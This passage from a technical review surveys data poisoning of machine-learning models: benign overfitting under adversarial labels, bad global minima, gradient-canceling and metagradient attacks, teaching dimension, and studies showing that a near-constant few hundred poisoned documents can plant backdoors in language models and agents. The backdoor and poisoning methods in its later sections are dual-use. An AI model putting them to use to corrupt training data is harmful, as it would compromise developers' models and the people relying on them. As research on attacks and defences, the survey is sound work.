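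For classification in one dimension, the proof of the √p limit depends mainly on how often neighbouring labels differ. Since k wrong labels create at most 2k such differences, the proof appears to hold even if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. For Nadaraya-Watson predictors, one lower bound on the error comes from the event that all k nearest labels are wrong. Under random noise this event has probability p^k, but an adversary can make it certain at a chosen input by changing k labels.

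Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, allow adversarial labels from the start. Their data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, one for each class, and an adversary can make the probability of a wrong label depend on the input, as long as it averages at most η. They train a two-layer network with a smoothed leaky ReLU by gradient descent on the logistic loss. With high probability, it fits every training label and its error on new, equally noisy data is at most

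η + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where C is a constant. No classifier can do much better than η when each label flips independently with that probability.

The proof has to show that wrong points don't dominate training. Under the logistic loss, a point the network classifies badly contributes more to the gradient than one it classifies well, so a few wrong points that remain badly classified could outweigh many correct ones. Frei and colleagues show that this doesn't happen when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Fitting one point then hardly changes the output at the others, and the contributions of any two points stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. If η is small enough, the correct majority determines how the network classifies new inputs.

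This argument uses only the geometry of the inputs and the number of wrong labels, so it appears to cover an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which labels to flip, although this is not stated in the theorem. It does not cover an adversary who can add arbitrary inputs, because it requires all inputs to have similar lengths and be nearly perpendicular to each other. The first requirement excludes points like the distant one in Lyu and colleagues' construction, and the second excludes many copies of one input.

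The theorem also requires the input dimension to be at least a constant times n²·log n. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, so even without the constant and the logarithm, the condition would allow only about 55 training images. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) requires only a dimension proportional to n, for networks trained with a different loss and with k of the n labels flipped.

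*Deep lifts* (2026) considers an adversary who sees all the inputs and then changes up to a given number of labels by a bounded amount, but cannot change the inputs. It proves a guarantee for a procedure that draws an interpolating network instead of training one by gradient descent. If the adversary changes a fixed share of the labels, the bound on the error levels off with more data at a value proportional to that share, instead of going to zero, which is tempered behavior.

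### Perfect fits that are bad elsewhere

Even when every label is correct, a network can fit all its training points and still predict badly elsewhere. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether ordinary training would end at such a fit if it started from bad weights. To produce these weights, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random part of each copy, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted the random labels as closely as it could. Then they continued training it on only the original images, with their correct labels.

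The experiment used four image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four data sets (CIFAR10, CIFAR100, CINIC10 and a reduced version of ImageNet), with five random seeds for each combination. Plain stochastic gradient descent fitted the correct labels perfectly in nearly all cases, about as fast as it does from random weights. But accuracy on new images was up to 40 per cent lower than when training started from random weights, with the largest drop on CIFAR100.

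The effect disappeared when training included three common additions together. Data augmentation supplies randomly cropped and flipped versions of the training images, L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and momentum carries part of each step over into the next. The table shows the average test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR10.

| Additions to plain training | Random starting weights | Starting weights from random labels |
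|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and L2 | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The distance the weights move during training suggests why plain training fails. Liu and colleagues divided this distance by the size of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, plain training moved the weights by 0.95 from a random start but by only 0.21 from the bad start, so it found a perfect fit close to the bad weights. With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4. Part of this increase may reflect smaller final weights, since L2 regularization shrinks them.

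Liu and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on two-dimensional data, with 50 points from each of two well-separated clusters. Starting from random weights, the network learned a simple boundary between the clusters. When they trained it first on random labels and then on the correct ones, it still classified every training point correctly, but its boundary was needlessly complicated and passed close to many of the points.

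These experiments show that bad perfect fits exist and that training can reach them, but not that a few added points are enough for this to happen. The random labels affect only the starting weights for the final training, and they outnumber the original training images. With ten copies per image, CIFAR10's 50,000 training images yield 500,000 randomly labelled ones. In Holzmüller and Steinwart's theorem, by contrast, training starts from ordinary random weights and the added points stay in the training set. Liu and colleagues found that more copies per image lowered the final accuracy further, at first quickly and then more slowly.

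In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), one reviewer objected that Liao and colleagues had already trained networks on random labels and then on correct ones, and had found that test accuracy depended on how many labels were random. Liu and colleagues cite that work and point out that its drop in accuracy was smaller than theirs. The same reviewer doubted that regularization explained the recovery, because a large learning rate after the switch to correct labels might by itself erase the bad starting weights, and the paper did not test different rates. Liu and colleagues accept that unusual learning rates could let plain training escape those weights, but they used standard schedules throughout to isolate the effect of regularization.

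Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues rebuilt part of the experiment from *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* in a different software library, and published a replication report with the same title. They tested only ResNet18 on CIFAR10, with five random seeds, and compared plain training with the combination of all three additions. Their accuracy curves closely matched the originals, and they confirmed the main claim. However, they measured weight sizes around 10⁵, while the original paper reports values around 10⁵⁰. They also noticed that the original code blanks out single colour channels instead of whole pixels. They questioned the term "global minimum" because a network that classifies every training image correctly may not have reached the lowest possible loss.

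## Choosing points so that training reaches a chosen function

Liu and colleagues made training end at a bad fit by starting it from bad weights. Someone who controls only a few training points cannot choose the starting weights, but may be able to choose points that make training end at particular weights. To do so, they have to work backwards from a target function to data that would produce it. An attacker can use such data to do harm, and a teacher can use it to convey a function with as few examples as possible.

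### When the added points cancel the clean data

The gradient of the total loss is a sum with one term for each training point, so the target weights are a stationary point exactly when the terms from the added points cancel those from the clean data.

When the model f(x) = wx is trained with half the squared error as the loss, each point (x, y) contributes x(wx − y) to the gradient. The clean points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give a slope of 1. At the target slope w = −1, they contribute −2, −8 and −18, or −28 in total, so an added point at x = 4 must contribute 28 to make the total gradient zero. Solving 4·(−4 − y′) = 28 gives the label y′ = −11. The least-squares slope for all four points is then (14 − 44)/(14 + 16) = −1. With ten copies of the clean data, the clean points contribute −280, so the label of the single added point must be −74.

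If the line can also have an intercept, the added point has to satisfy both least-squares equations from the three-point construction. A single point can do this if its input can also be chosen. For example, adding (7/3, −43/3) to the three clean points makes −x the least-squares line. Holzmüller and Steinwart's lemma requires a zero intercept but no particular slope, so they can fix the added input in advance and adjust only the label.

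For a convex loss, every stationary point is a global minimum. If there is only one minimum, as there is here, any sound training method ends at it, so cancellation is enough to reach the chosen function. For a network, cancellation is necessary but not sufficient. For example, f(x) = vax has two weights, v and a, and the loss gradient at v = a = 0 is zero on any data set, so the zero function is stationary without any added points. But on the three clean points this is a saddle point, and gradient descent with small steps from random weights almost never ends there. In a wide network trained on Holzmüller and Steinwart's six-point set, the weights that fit all six points exactly also have zero gradient, but training ends at the flat line instead.

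### Choosing points, then training

An attacker often has no particular weights in mind and simply wants the trained model to do badly on new data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write this as a problem with two levels:

choose the added points to maximize L(validation data, w*),
where w* minimizes L(clean data and added points, w).

L is the loss, and the validation data stand in for the unseen test data. The paper treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond. The attacker is the leader, and the developer who trains the model is the follower.

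The validation loss depends on the added points only through w*. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to an added point z is

dL/dz = (dL/dw*) · (dw*/dz).

The second factor is harder to compute, because it measures how the outcome of training responds to a change in the data. When a line through the origin is fitted with an added point (4, y′), the trained slope is w* = (14 + 4y′)/30, so raising the label by 1 raises the slope by 4/30, about 0.133. A network has no such formula for w*. One can either assume that training has reached a minimum and differentiate the condition that the gradient is zero there, or differentiate the training steps themselves.

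### Influence functions

The assumption that training has reached a minimum leads to influence functions, which Hampel developed for statistics and Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimize the average loss over n points, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that average. If the weight of a training point z in the average rises by a small amount ε, the trained weights change at the rate

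dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss at z. Removing the point lowers its weight by 1/n, so the formula predicts a change of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)/n. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the loss at a test point gives the predicted change in that loss, without any retraining.

The formula is exact only for very small changes, so it can be inaccurate when we remove one point from a small data set. Suppose we remove (4, −11) from the four points above. The gradient at that point is 28 and the second derivative of the total loss is 30, so the formula predicts that the slope will change by 28/30, from −1 to −0.07. The true slope after removal is 1. The estimate is poor because the added point itself contributes 16 of the 30 to the second derivative. If we use ten copies of the clean data and change the added point's label to −74, the predicted change is 1.79,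 much closer to the true change of 2.

In neural networks, H also has no inverse at any minimum, because different weights can give the same function and the loss is therefore flat in some direction. Practitioners usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, which makes it invertible but changes the estimate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that such methods lose their guarantees when the loss is not convex, and that approximating the inverse Hessian of a large model usually reduces accuracy. These methods also cannot account for settings like the learning rate, which affect training but do not appear in the loss.

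An influence function can miss the effect of an added point, as the one-unit network relu(ax) from the first section shows. The solution a = 1 fits the added point (4, 4) perfectly, so the point's gradient there is zero and the influence function predicts no effect. But with large steps, adding this point made training overshoot and end at a = −1.

Tests on real networks gave mixed results. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that for some networks good estimates depended on training with a penalty on large weights. In 2022, Bae and colleagues traced the gap between the estimates and actual retraining to five sources of error. They found that the estimates often describe quite well how an already trained network responds when its weights and its other predictions must stay close to their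 original values. An influence function may therefore help find mislabelled examples in a trained network's data and still predict poorly what a new training run would do.

### Aiming at a chosen classifier

The two-level problem becomes easier if the attacker first chooses a target classifier. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), the attacker adds the point where the current classifier's loss most exceeds the target's, retrains to move the classifier towards the target, and repeats.

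For convex losses with suitable regularization, Suya and colleagues prove that this method converges to any target that some training set could produce. After T added points, the trained classifier's loss exceeds the target's by at most about (log T)/T at any possible point. The bound also grows with the target's excess loss on the clean data, so a target that fits the clean data fairly well takes fewer added points to reach.

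The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of added points needed, however they are chosen. Ignoring regularization, suppose another classifier's total loss on the clean data is lower than the target's by D, and no single point can favour the target over that classifier by more than M in loss. Then fewer than D/M added points cannot make the target the best classifier. For least squares with labels of any size, M is infinite and the bound is zero, which is consistent with the single point (4, −11) being enough.

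The experiments used support vector machines to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish in images. The lower bounds in the table apply to the classifiers that the attack actually produced.

| Task and number of clean points | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of the target | Added points | Accuracy after training | Lower bound on added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 13,007 | 98.9% | 94.0% | 1,737 | 94.6% | 874 |
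| Digits, 13,007 | 98.9% | 88.8% | 5,458 | 90.2% | 3,850 |
| Dogs and fish, 1,800 | 98.5% | 89.3% | 32 | 89.8% | 15 |
| Dogs and fish, 1,800 | 98.5% | 67.2% | 169 | 71.7% | 83 |

Lowering accuracy on the digits by about nine percentage points required adding 42 per cent as many points as were in the clean set, while a similar drop on the dogs and fish required less than 2 per cent. Each dog or fish image enters the classifier as 2,048 numbers from a fixed, previously trained network. This exceeds the number of training images, so the clean data constrain the classifier weakly in many directions, which may be why fewer added points were enough.

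Added points can reduce accuracy on a chosen subgroup much more than they reduce overall accuracy. On census data with 15,682 training examples, Suya and colleagues picked a cluster of low-income people, all of whom the clean classifier labelled correctly. After training with 1,866 added points, the classifier labelled only 0.5 per cent of them correctly. No method could produce that exact classifier with fewer than about 1,667 points. However, an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues used about 1,490 points to produce a different classifier that did almost as much damage, with 1.1 per cent accuracy on the same cluster.

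Koh and colleagues showed that for binary classifiers of this type, two distinct points, one from each class, can replace any larger set of added points. But these two points generally have to be copied many times, so the total number of added points can still be large.

### Which targets a given share of points can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, used the cancellation condition to define a threshold on the ratio of added to clean points. They call target weights reachable at a given ratio if some choice of added points makes the gradient at those weights zero. For least squares with unbounded inputs and labels, every target is reachable at any ratio above zero, because a single point can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient.

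In logistic regression, a single point can contribute only a limited amount toward the target. For a target w and a point x with label y = ±1, let t = y(w·x), which is positive if the target classifies the point correctly. The dot product of w with the gradient of the loss ln(1 + e^(−t)) is −t/(1 + e^t). This is positive when the target gets the point wrong, and grows as the mistake gets worse. When the target is right, it is negative but never below −0.278, because the loss is nearly flat where the target is already confident. Each added point can therefore subtract at most 0.278 from the clean data's total. The threshold ratio of added to clean points is the average of −t/(1 + e^t) over the clean data, divided by 0.278. If the average is negative, any ratio is enough.

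A calculation that is not in the paper shows how strongly the threshold depends on the target. Let the clean inputs be 1, 2 and 3, all with the label +1, and let the score be wx, so every negative w misclassifies all three. At w = −1 the clean points contribute 0.73, 1.76 and 2.86, or 5.35 in total. Each added point can cancel at most 0.278 of this, so at least 20 are needed. At w = −0.05 the total is only 0.16, and one point with the label −1 at x = 7.9 cancels it. The less confident target therefore needs far fewer added points, although both make the same mistakes on the clean inputs.

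Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on a two-dimensional set of 200 points. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, adjusts the added points to make the total gradient at the target as small as possible. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 100 per cent to zero only once the ratio reached the threshold.

For a network, the same calculation applied to the last layer gives a necessary condition. Training can reach the target only if the last layer's gradients can cancel. The gradients of the earlier layers must also cancel at the same time, and training must end at those weights.

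### Why early attacks on neural networks were weak

Early attacks worked much better against support vector machines and logistic regression than against neural networks. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) after adding points equal to 3 per cent of the clean training set. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) approximates dw*/dz by working back through a few training steps. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the method of Lu and colleagues (2022), uses the inverse Hessian.

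| Model and data | Clean data only | Flipped labels | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Gradient Canceling, pixels kept in the clean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
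| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.8% | not tested | 89.4% | 81.2% | not tested |

One reason for the weak results is that networks lose little accuracy from wrong labels alone. When Lu and colleagues added as many points with flipped labels as there were clean points, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by 0.1 percentage points or less. Linear models lose more, even when the errors are random. In Khan and Abusaqer's *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the accuracy of logistic regression on 8,000 MNIST digits fell from 90.1 to 87.7 per cent when 5 per cent of the labels were wrong at random, and to 83.0 per cent when 20 per cent were.

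Another reason is that several attacks did not properly model how the network would respond to the added points. Some took their target weights from a model trained on many flipped labels, which does not work for networks because such a model is still accurate. Others maximized the loss on the training set, but a point can have a high training loss without affecting new predictions. In a test of TGDA on the three-layer network, final accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the attack let the network take 20 training steps for each adjustment of the added points, but by only 0.02 percentage points when it held the network's weights fixed.

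Most attacks were also slow because they produced their points one at a time, so researchers often tested them on small subsets, such as 1,000 digits. The back-gradient attack looked effective on a small subset but had little effect on the full dataset, where it took 2,153 hours against the convolutional network. TGDA trains a separate network that generates all the added images at once from clean ones, and took 75 hours.

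Better computation alone would probably not have been enough. For the target weights in the Gradient Canceling experiments on networks, Lu and colleagues calculated reachability thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48, so reaching the targets would take roughly one to two and a half added points for every clean one. These figures use the two-class formula, which matched the experiments better. The threshold they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower, but still far above 3 per cent.

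An attack can lower a network's accuracy even when it cannot reach its target weights. On CIFAR-10, the target weights for ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 73.3 per cent. Gradient Canceling reduced the network's accuracy to 81.2 per cent at a ratio of 0.03, 78.6 per cent at 0.1, and 75.0 per cent at the threshold of 1.29. Most of the drop had therefore already occurred at a ratio of 0.03. Keeping the pixels within the range of the clean images made the drop 40 to 50 per cent smaller (last column of the table), so much of the damage also depended on extreme pixel values.

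The attack's effect also depends on what the attacker knows about the model being trained. Points that TGDA computed for logistic regression lowered its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the two networks by less than 0.3. Points computed for the convolutional network carried over better, lowering the accuracy of all three models by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

### Differentiating through training

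One can differentiate the whole training run as a single long calculation, without assuming that it has reached a minimum. Engstrom and colleagues call the result a metagradient. If sₜ is the weights and other quantities that training keeps after t steps, and z is the training data, each step computes sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). A change in z directly affects every step, and the chain rule adds up these effects after following each one through all the later steps.

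For the line through the origin and the added point (4, y′), a gradient step of size 0.01 on the total loss is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − 0.01·(30wₜ − 14 − 4y′).

Differentiating the step with respect to the label y′ gives dₜ₊₁ = 0.7·dₜ + 0.04, where dₜ is the derivative of wₜ. From d₀ = 0, the derivative rises to 0.04 after one step and 0.068 after two, and it approaches 4/30, or about 0.133, as training continues. The calculation based on the minimum gives 0.133 regardless of the number of steps, which is about twice the correct value for a developer who stops after two. The difference could be far greater in the wide networks of the three-point theorem, where the slowest errors take thousands of steps to halve.

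The calculation runs backwards through training and needs the weights from every step, which take a lot of memory for a large network. Engstrom and colleagues store only some of them and repeat parts of the training run to recover the rest. With T steps and a constant k that the user chooses, their algorithm stores on the order of k·log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. The derivative is exact, apart from rounding, and they computed it for models with up to two billion weights.

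An exact derivative is not always useful, because in ordinary training a tiny change in the data can shift the result erratically. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients were often infinite, so they changed the training procedure to make the result vary more smoothly with the data. They used wider networks, replaced max pooling with average pooling, normalized values before each activation function instead of after it, and scaled down the final output.

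They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5 per cent, while keeping all pixel values valid. The altered images replaced clean ones, so this attacker had slightly more power than one who can only add points. Test accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent, below the 83 per cent that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Under the same limit on pixels, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the larger drops reported in the 2023 paper to pixel values that no real image could have.

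Each round of the attack trained a new network from fresh random weights on newly shuffled data, so the result does not depend on one lucky starting point. But the attacker knew the training procedure, which had been made smooth. On a standard version of the procedure, the altered images lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. The attack was therefore less effective there, but it still lowered accuracy much more than the earlier method did under the same limits.

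These experiments show that a small share of computed training points can considerably harm a deep network. They do not establish the minimum number needed, because a failed search may have missed points that would have worked.

### Teaching with as few examples as possible

Machine teaching provides lower bounds on the number of points needed. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1995) considers a known class of rules and a learner that may pick any rule consistent with the examples. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples consistent with that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that is hardest to teach.

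Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each rule gives the label 1 to numbers at or above some threshold and 0 to the rest. The examples 37 with label 0 and 38 with label 1 are enough to teach the threshold 38. The teaching dimension is two, however many numbers there are. For other classes it can be as large as the set of inputs. If each rule gives the label 1 to at most one number, teaching the rule that gives every number the label 0 takes all 100 examples, because each example eliminates only one alternative.

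Under this definition, no finite set can teach a function to a wide ReLU network. The network can fit any finite set of points and still take any value between them, as the tents in the first section showed. A finite teaching set exists only if training favors some of the functions that fit the points over others, so it depends on the implicit bias of training.

If a learner joins neighbouring training points with straight lines and extends the two outermost lines, n points give a function with at most n − 2 kinks. A piecewise linear function with K kinks therefore takes at least K + 2 points, and one point at each kink plus one beyond the outermost kink on each side are enough. For example, the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) make the learner produce |x| everywhere. If the training set already contains clean data, the learned function still passes through them, so adding points at new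 inputs can produce only functions that agree with the clean data.

Liu and Zhu, in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2016), calculated the smallest teaching sets for learners that minimize the total loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖². Suppose the learner is a support vector machine with one weight, λ = 1 and the target w = 3. The penalty pulls the weight towards zero with a force of λw = 3, which the examples have to balance. An example with input x and label +1 pulls the other way with a force of at most x, and only if wx is at most 1, so each example can pull with a force of at most 1/3. Teaching this weight therefore takes at least nine examples, and nine copies of (1/3, +1) are enough. In general, the number is λ‖w‖², rounded up.

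The number of examples needed depends on the loss. For the same target, regression with the squared loss takes one example, such as (1, 6), because the label can be as large as necessary. Logistic regression takes 33, since the bound is λ‖w‖²/0.278. The constant 0.278 also appears in the reachability threshold, and in both places it is the most that one point can contribute towards the target. The points have to overcome the penalty on the weights in teaching, and the clean data in poisoning. A teacher who cares only about the predicted class, not the exact weight, needs one example in all three cases.

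The best examples also depend on the learner. Barati and colleagues trained a polynomial classifier of degree 30 on points labelled by a simple rule that splits an interval in half. With equally spaced points, the classifier failed to learn the rule throughout the interval, even when there were many more than 30 points. When the points were spaced more closely towards the ends, in a Chebyshev grid, it learned the rule from about as many points as its degree. For neural networks, they found no single arrangement that suited every target function.

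Liu and Zhu's counts are exact because their learners minimize a convex loss and always reach the minimum. For a network that trains until its gradient is zero, the limits on what each point can contribute to the last layer still give a lower bound on the number of points needed to reach a given set of target weights. But no similar count guarantees that training will reach those weights, because it may end at a different stationary point.

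## Whether the number or the share of added points decides

In the teaching problem, the number of examples needed depends on the penalty on the weights, whereas Lu and colleagues' reachability threshold is a ratio of added to clean points. Whether the number or the share decides matters most for large data sets. If a change takes 1 per cent of the data, an attacker needs ten points in a set of 1,000 but ten million in a set of a billion. If it takes 250 points whatever the size of the set, a larger data set offers no more protection than a small one.

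Either the number or the share of added points can set the limit, depending on whether the clean data counteract the change. Two small calculations with linear models, neither from a published study, illustrate the extremes.

### When the clean data pull against the change

A line y = wx fitted by least squares to N copies of the clean points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) has slope 1. An attacker wants to add points that change the slope to 0, but no input or label may exceed 3 in absolute value.

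The least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx², so it is zero only if the products of input and label sum to zero. The products of the clean points sum to 14N, and one added point can contribute at best 3·(−3) = −9. The attacker therefore needs at least 14N/9 points to bring the slope to zero, which is 2 points for N = 1, 156 for N = 100 and 15,556 for N = 10,000. As N grows, the added points' share of the whole set approaches 14/41, about 34 per cent.

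A smaller change in the slope requires a smaller share of added points, but that share still doesn't depend on N. Halving the slope requires 14N/27 copies of (3, −3), about 15 per cent of the resulting set. A single copy lowers the slope by 18/(14N + 9), which is 0.78 for N = 1 and 0.0013 for N = 1,000.

The limit of 3 is essential here because without it, one point could cancel the gradient of any number of clean points if its label grew with n, as the labels do in the three-point construction.

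### When the clean data have no bearing on the change

Now suppose each input has a second coordinate and we fit y = wx₁ + vx₂. If x₂ = 0 for all n clean points, the weight v does not affect the outputs at those points, so they contribute nothing to its gradient. If we then add one point with input (0, 1) and label 5, least squares sets v to 5 for every n.

Training gets there at a speed that doesn't depend on n either, if it takes one example at a time. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at v = 0, each visit to the added point moves v a tenth of the remaining distance to 5, so after t visits

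v = 5·(1 − 0.9ᵗ).

The value v is 3.26 after 10 visits to the added point and 4.79 after 30, whether training processes ten clean points between visits or ten million. Three copies of the point in each of ten passes through the data have the same effect as 30 copies in one pass. Full-batch gradient descent on the average loss also ends at v = 5, but it divides the point's gradient by n + 1, where n is the number of clean points, so it needs far more steps when n is large.

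Between the two extremes, some clean points may involve the second coordinate. If m of them have input (0, 1) and label 0, then k copies of the added point give v = 5k/(k + m). Here v depends only on the added points' share of the points that involve this coordinate. The same k points can therefore change the learned function by very different amounts in two data sets with the same n.

### What weight decay changes

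Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so it pulls v towards zero even when no clean point pulls it there. Suppose each step ends by multiplying the weights by 0.999. Between two visits to the added point, n clean steps multiply v by 0.999ⁿ. When n = 100, this factor is 0.90, and v settles at about 2.7 just after each visit. When n = 10,000, it is 0.00005, so v rises to 0.5 at each visit and fades almost to zero before the next.

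Weight decay thus makes the share matter again. The minimum of the loss also depends on the share if we add a penalty (λ/2)·v² to the average loss. With half the squared error as the loss at each point, the minimum is at v = 5s/(s + λ), where s is the share of added points. If we add the penalty to the total loss instead, the minimum is at v = 5k/(k + λ), which depends only on the number k of added points. Decay at every step corresponds to the first case, because its total strength grows with the number of steps between visits.

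### 250 documents in pretraining

Backdoors resemble the second calculation, because clean data almost never contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share determines if a language model learns a backdoor. Earlier experiments had usually fixed the share, for example at 0.1 per cent.

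The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which taught the model to produce meaningless text after a certain phrase. Three random seeds per combination gave 72 models.

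The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. At a rise of 50, the text was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

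These figures alone do not show that clean data have no effect, because the models trained on more clean text were also larger. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text are better evidence because they vary the amount of clean data at a fixed model size. Their results were also similar, but they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models.

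Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, although those with a lower share had processed more clean text in between. In another test, they inserted ten fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of ordinary training, with the learning rate held constant. In each case, the backdoor worked well after four poisoned batches.

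In one result, the number of poisoned examples alone did not decide the outcome, because the model needed more of them in total when a batch contained many. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer steps. The number of these steps resembles the number of visits in the second calculation.

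### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a trained model on a smaller, specialized data set. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Here too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example, however, the set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The data that contrasted most directly with the poison therefore grew in step with it, and only the amount of unrelated clean data varied independently.

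They also fitted a formula to the success rate:

success = 0.86·n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the data set and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. A fixed share would have required a hundred times as many. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same range equally well, so the slow growth might not continue beyond it.

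When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, 50 to 90 added examples were enough to make it switch languages in more than 80 per cent of cases, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate affected the number needed much more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training procedure.

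The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. Twenty poisoned examples could install the backdoor at the start, but not after the clean examples. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference. In the second calculation, neither effect would occur, because clean examples do not change v. In a real network the same weights serve many purposes, so clean training can overwrite a backdoor or make it harder to learn even if no clean example contains the trigger.

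### Limits of the 250-document result

The behaviors in these experiments are simple, and a model can learn them as a fixed response to a phrase. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that their result makes poisoning of training data more plausible, but does not accept that 250 documents could install a complex policy for leaking data in a leading model. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the leading models.

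The pretraining experiments don't include the safety training that commercial models go through. In a small simulation of such training, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Training on 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia. These examples directly countered the unwanted behavior, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could do only by chance.

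### More complex behavior and complete training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both limits at once in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through three stages of clean training that turned them into agents, which act on a computer instead of only writing text. The backdoor made the agent take a harmful action when a trigger was present. A test prompt counted as a success if the agent took that action in at least one of 32 attempts, a measure that favors the attacker.

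When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the success rate rose with model size. For the three models, from smallest to largest, it was 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent with a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, and 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent with a rare string of characters.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the share for the largest model and the rare string, with one run at each share. The success rate was 20.0 per cent at a share of 0.1 per cent, 0.8 per cent at 0.01 per cent, and 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent (2,500 documents). They attribute the slight rise at the lowest share to chance. The action never occurred on the same tasks without the trigger.

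Ten times as many documents as in Souly and colleagues' experiment had a small but measurable effect. The more complex behavior, the later training and the different measure of success could each explain why the results differ. These runs cannot separate the effect of the number of added documents from the effect of their share, because the corpus size stayed the same and both fell together. Separating them would require keeping the 2,500 documents and changing the amount of clean text.

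Smaller experiments on fine-tuning also suggest that the required number depends on what the model has to learn. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned examples per task and found that success fell steadily as the text the model had to produce got longer. In some cases, the models generalized beyond the ten examples. Examples that inserted years contained only seven distinct years, but the models fine-tuned on them produced 39 on average. When the examples inserted names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had been trained on.

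### Changing a preference without a trigger

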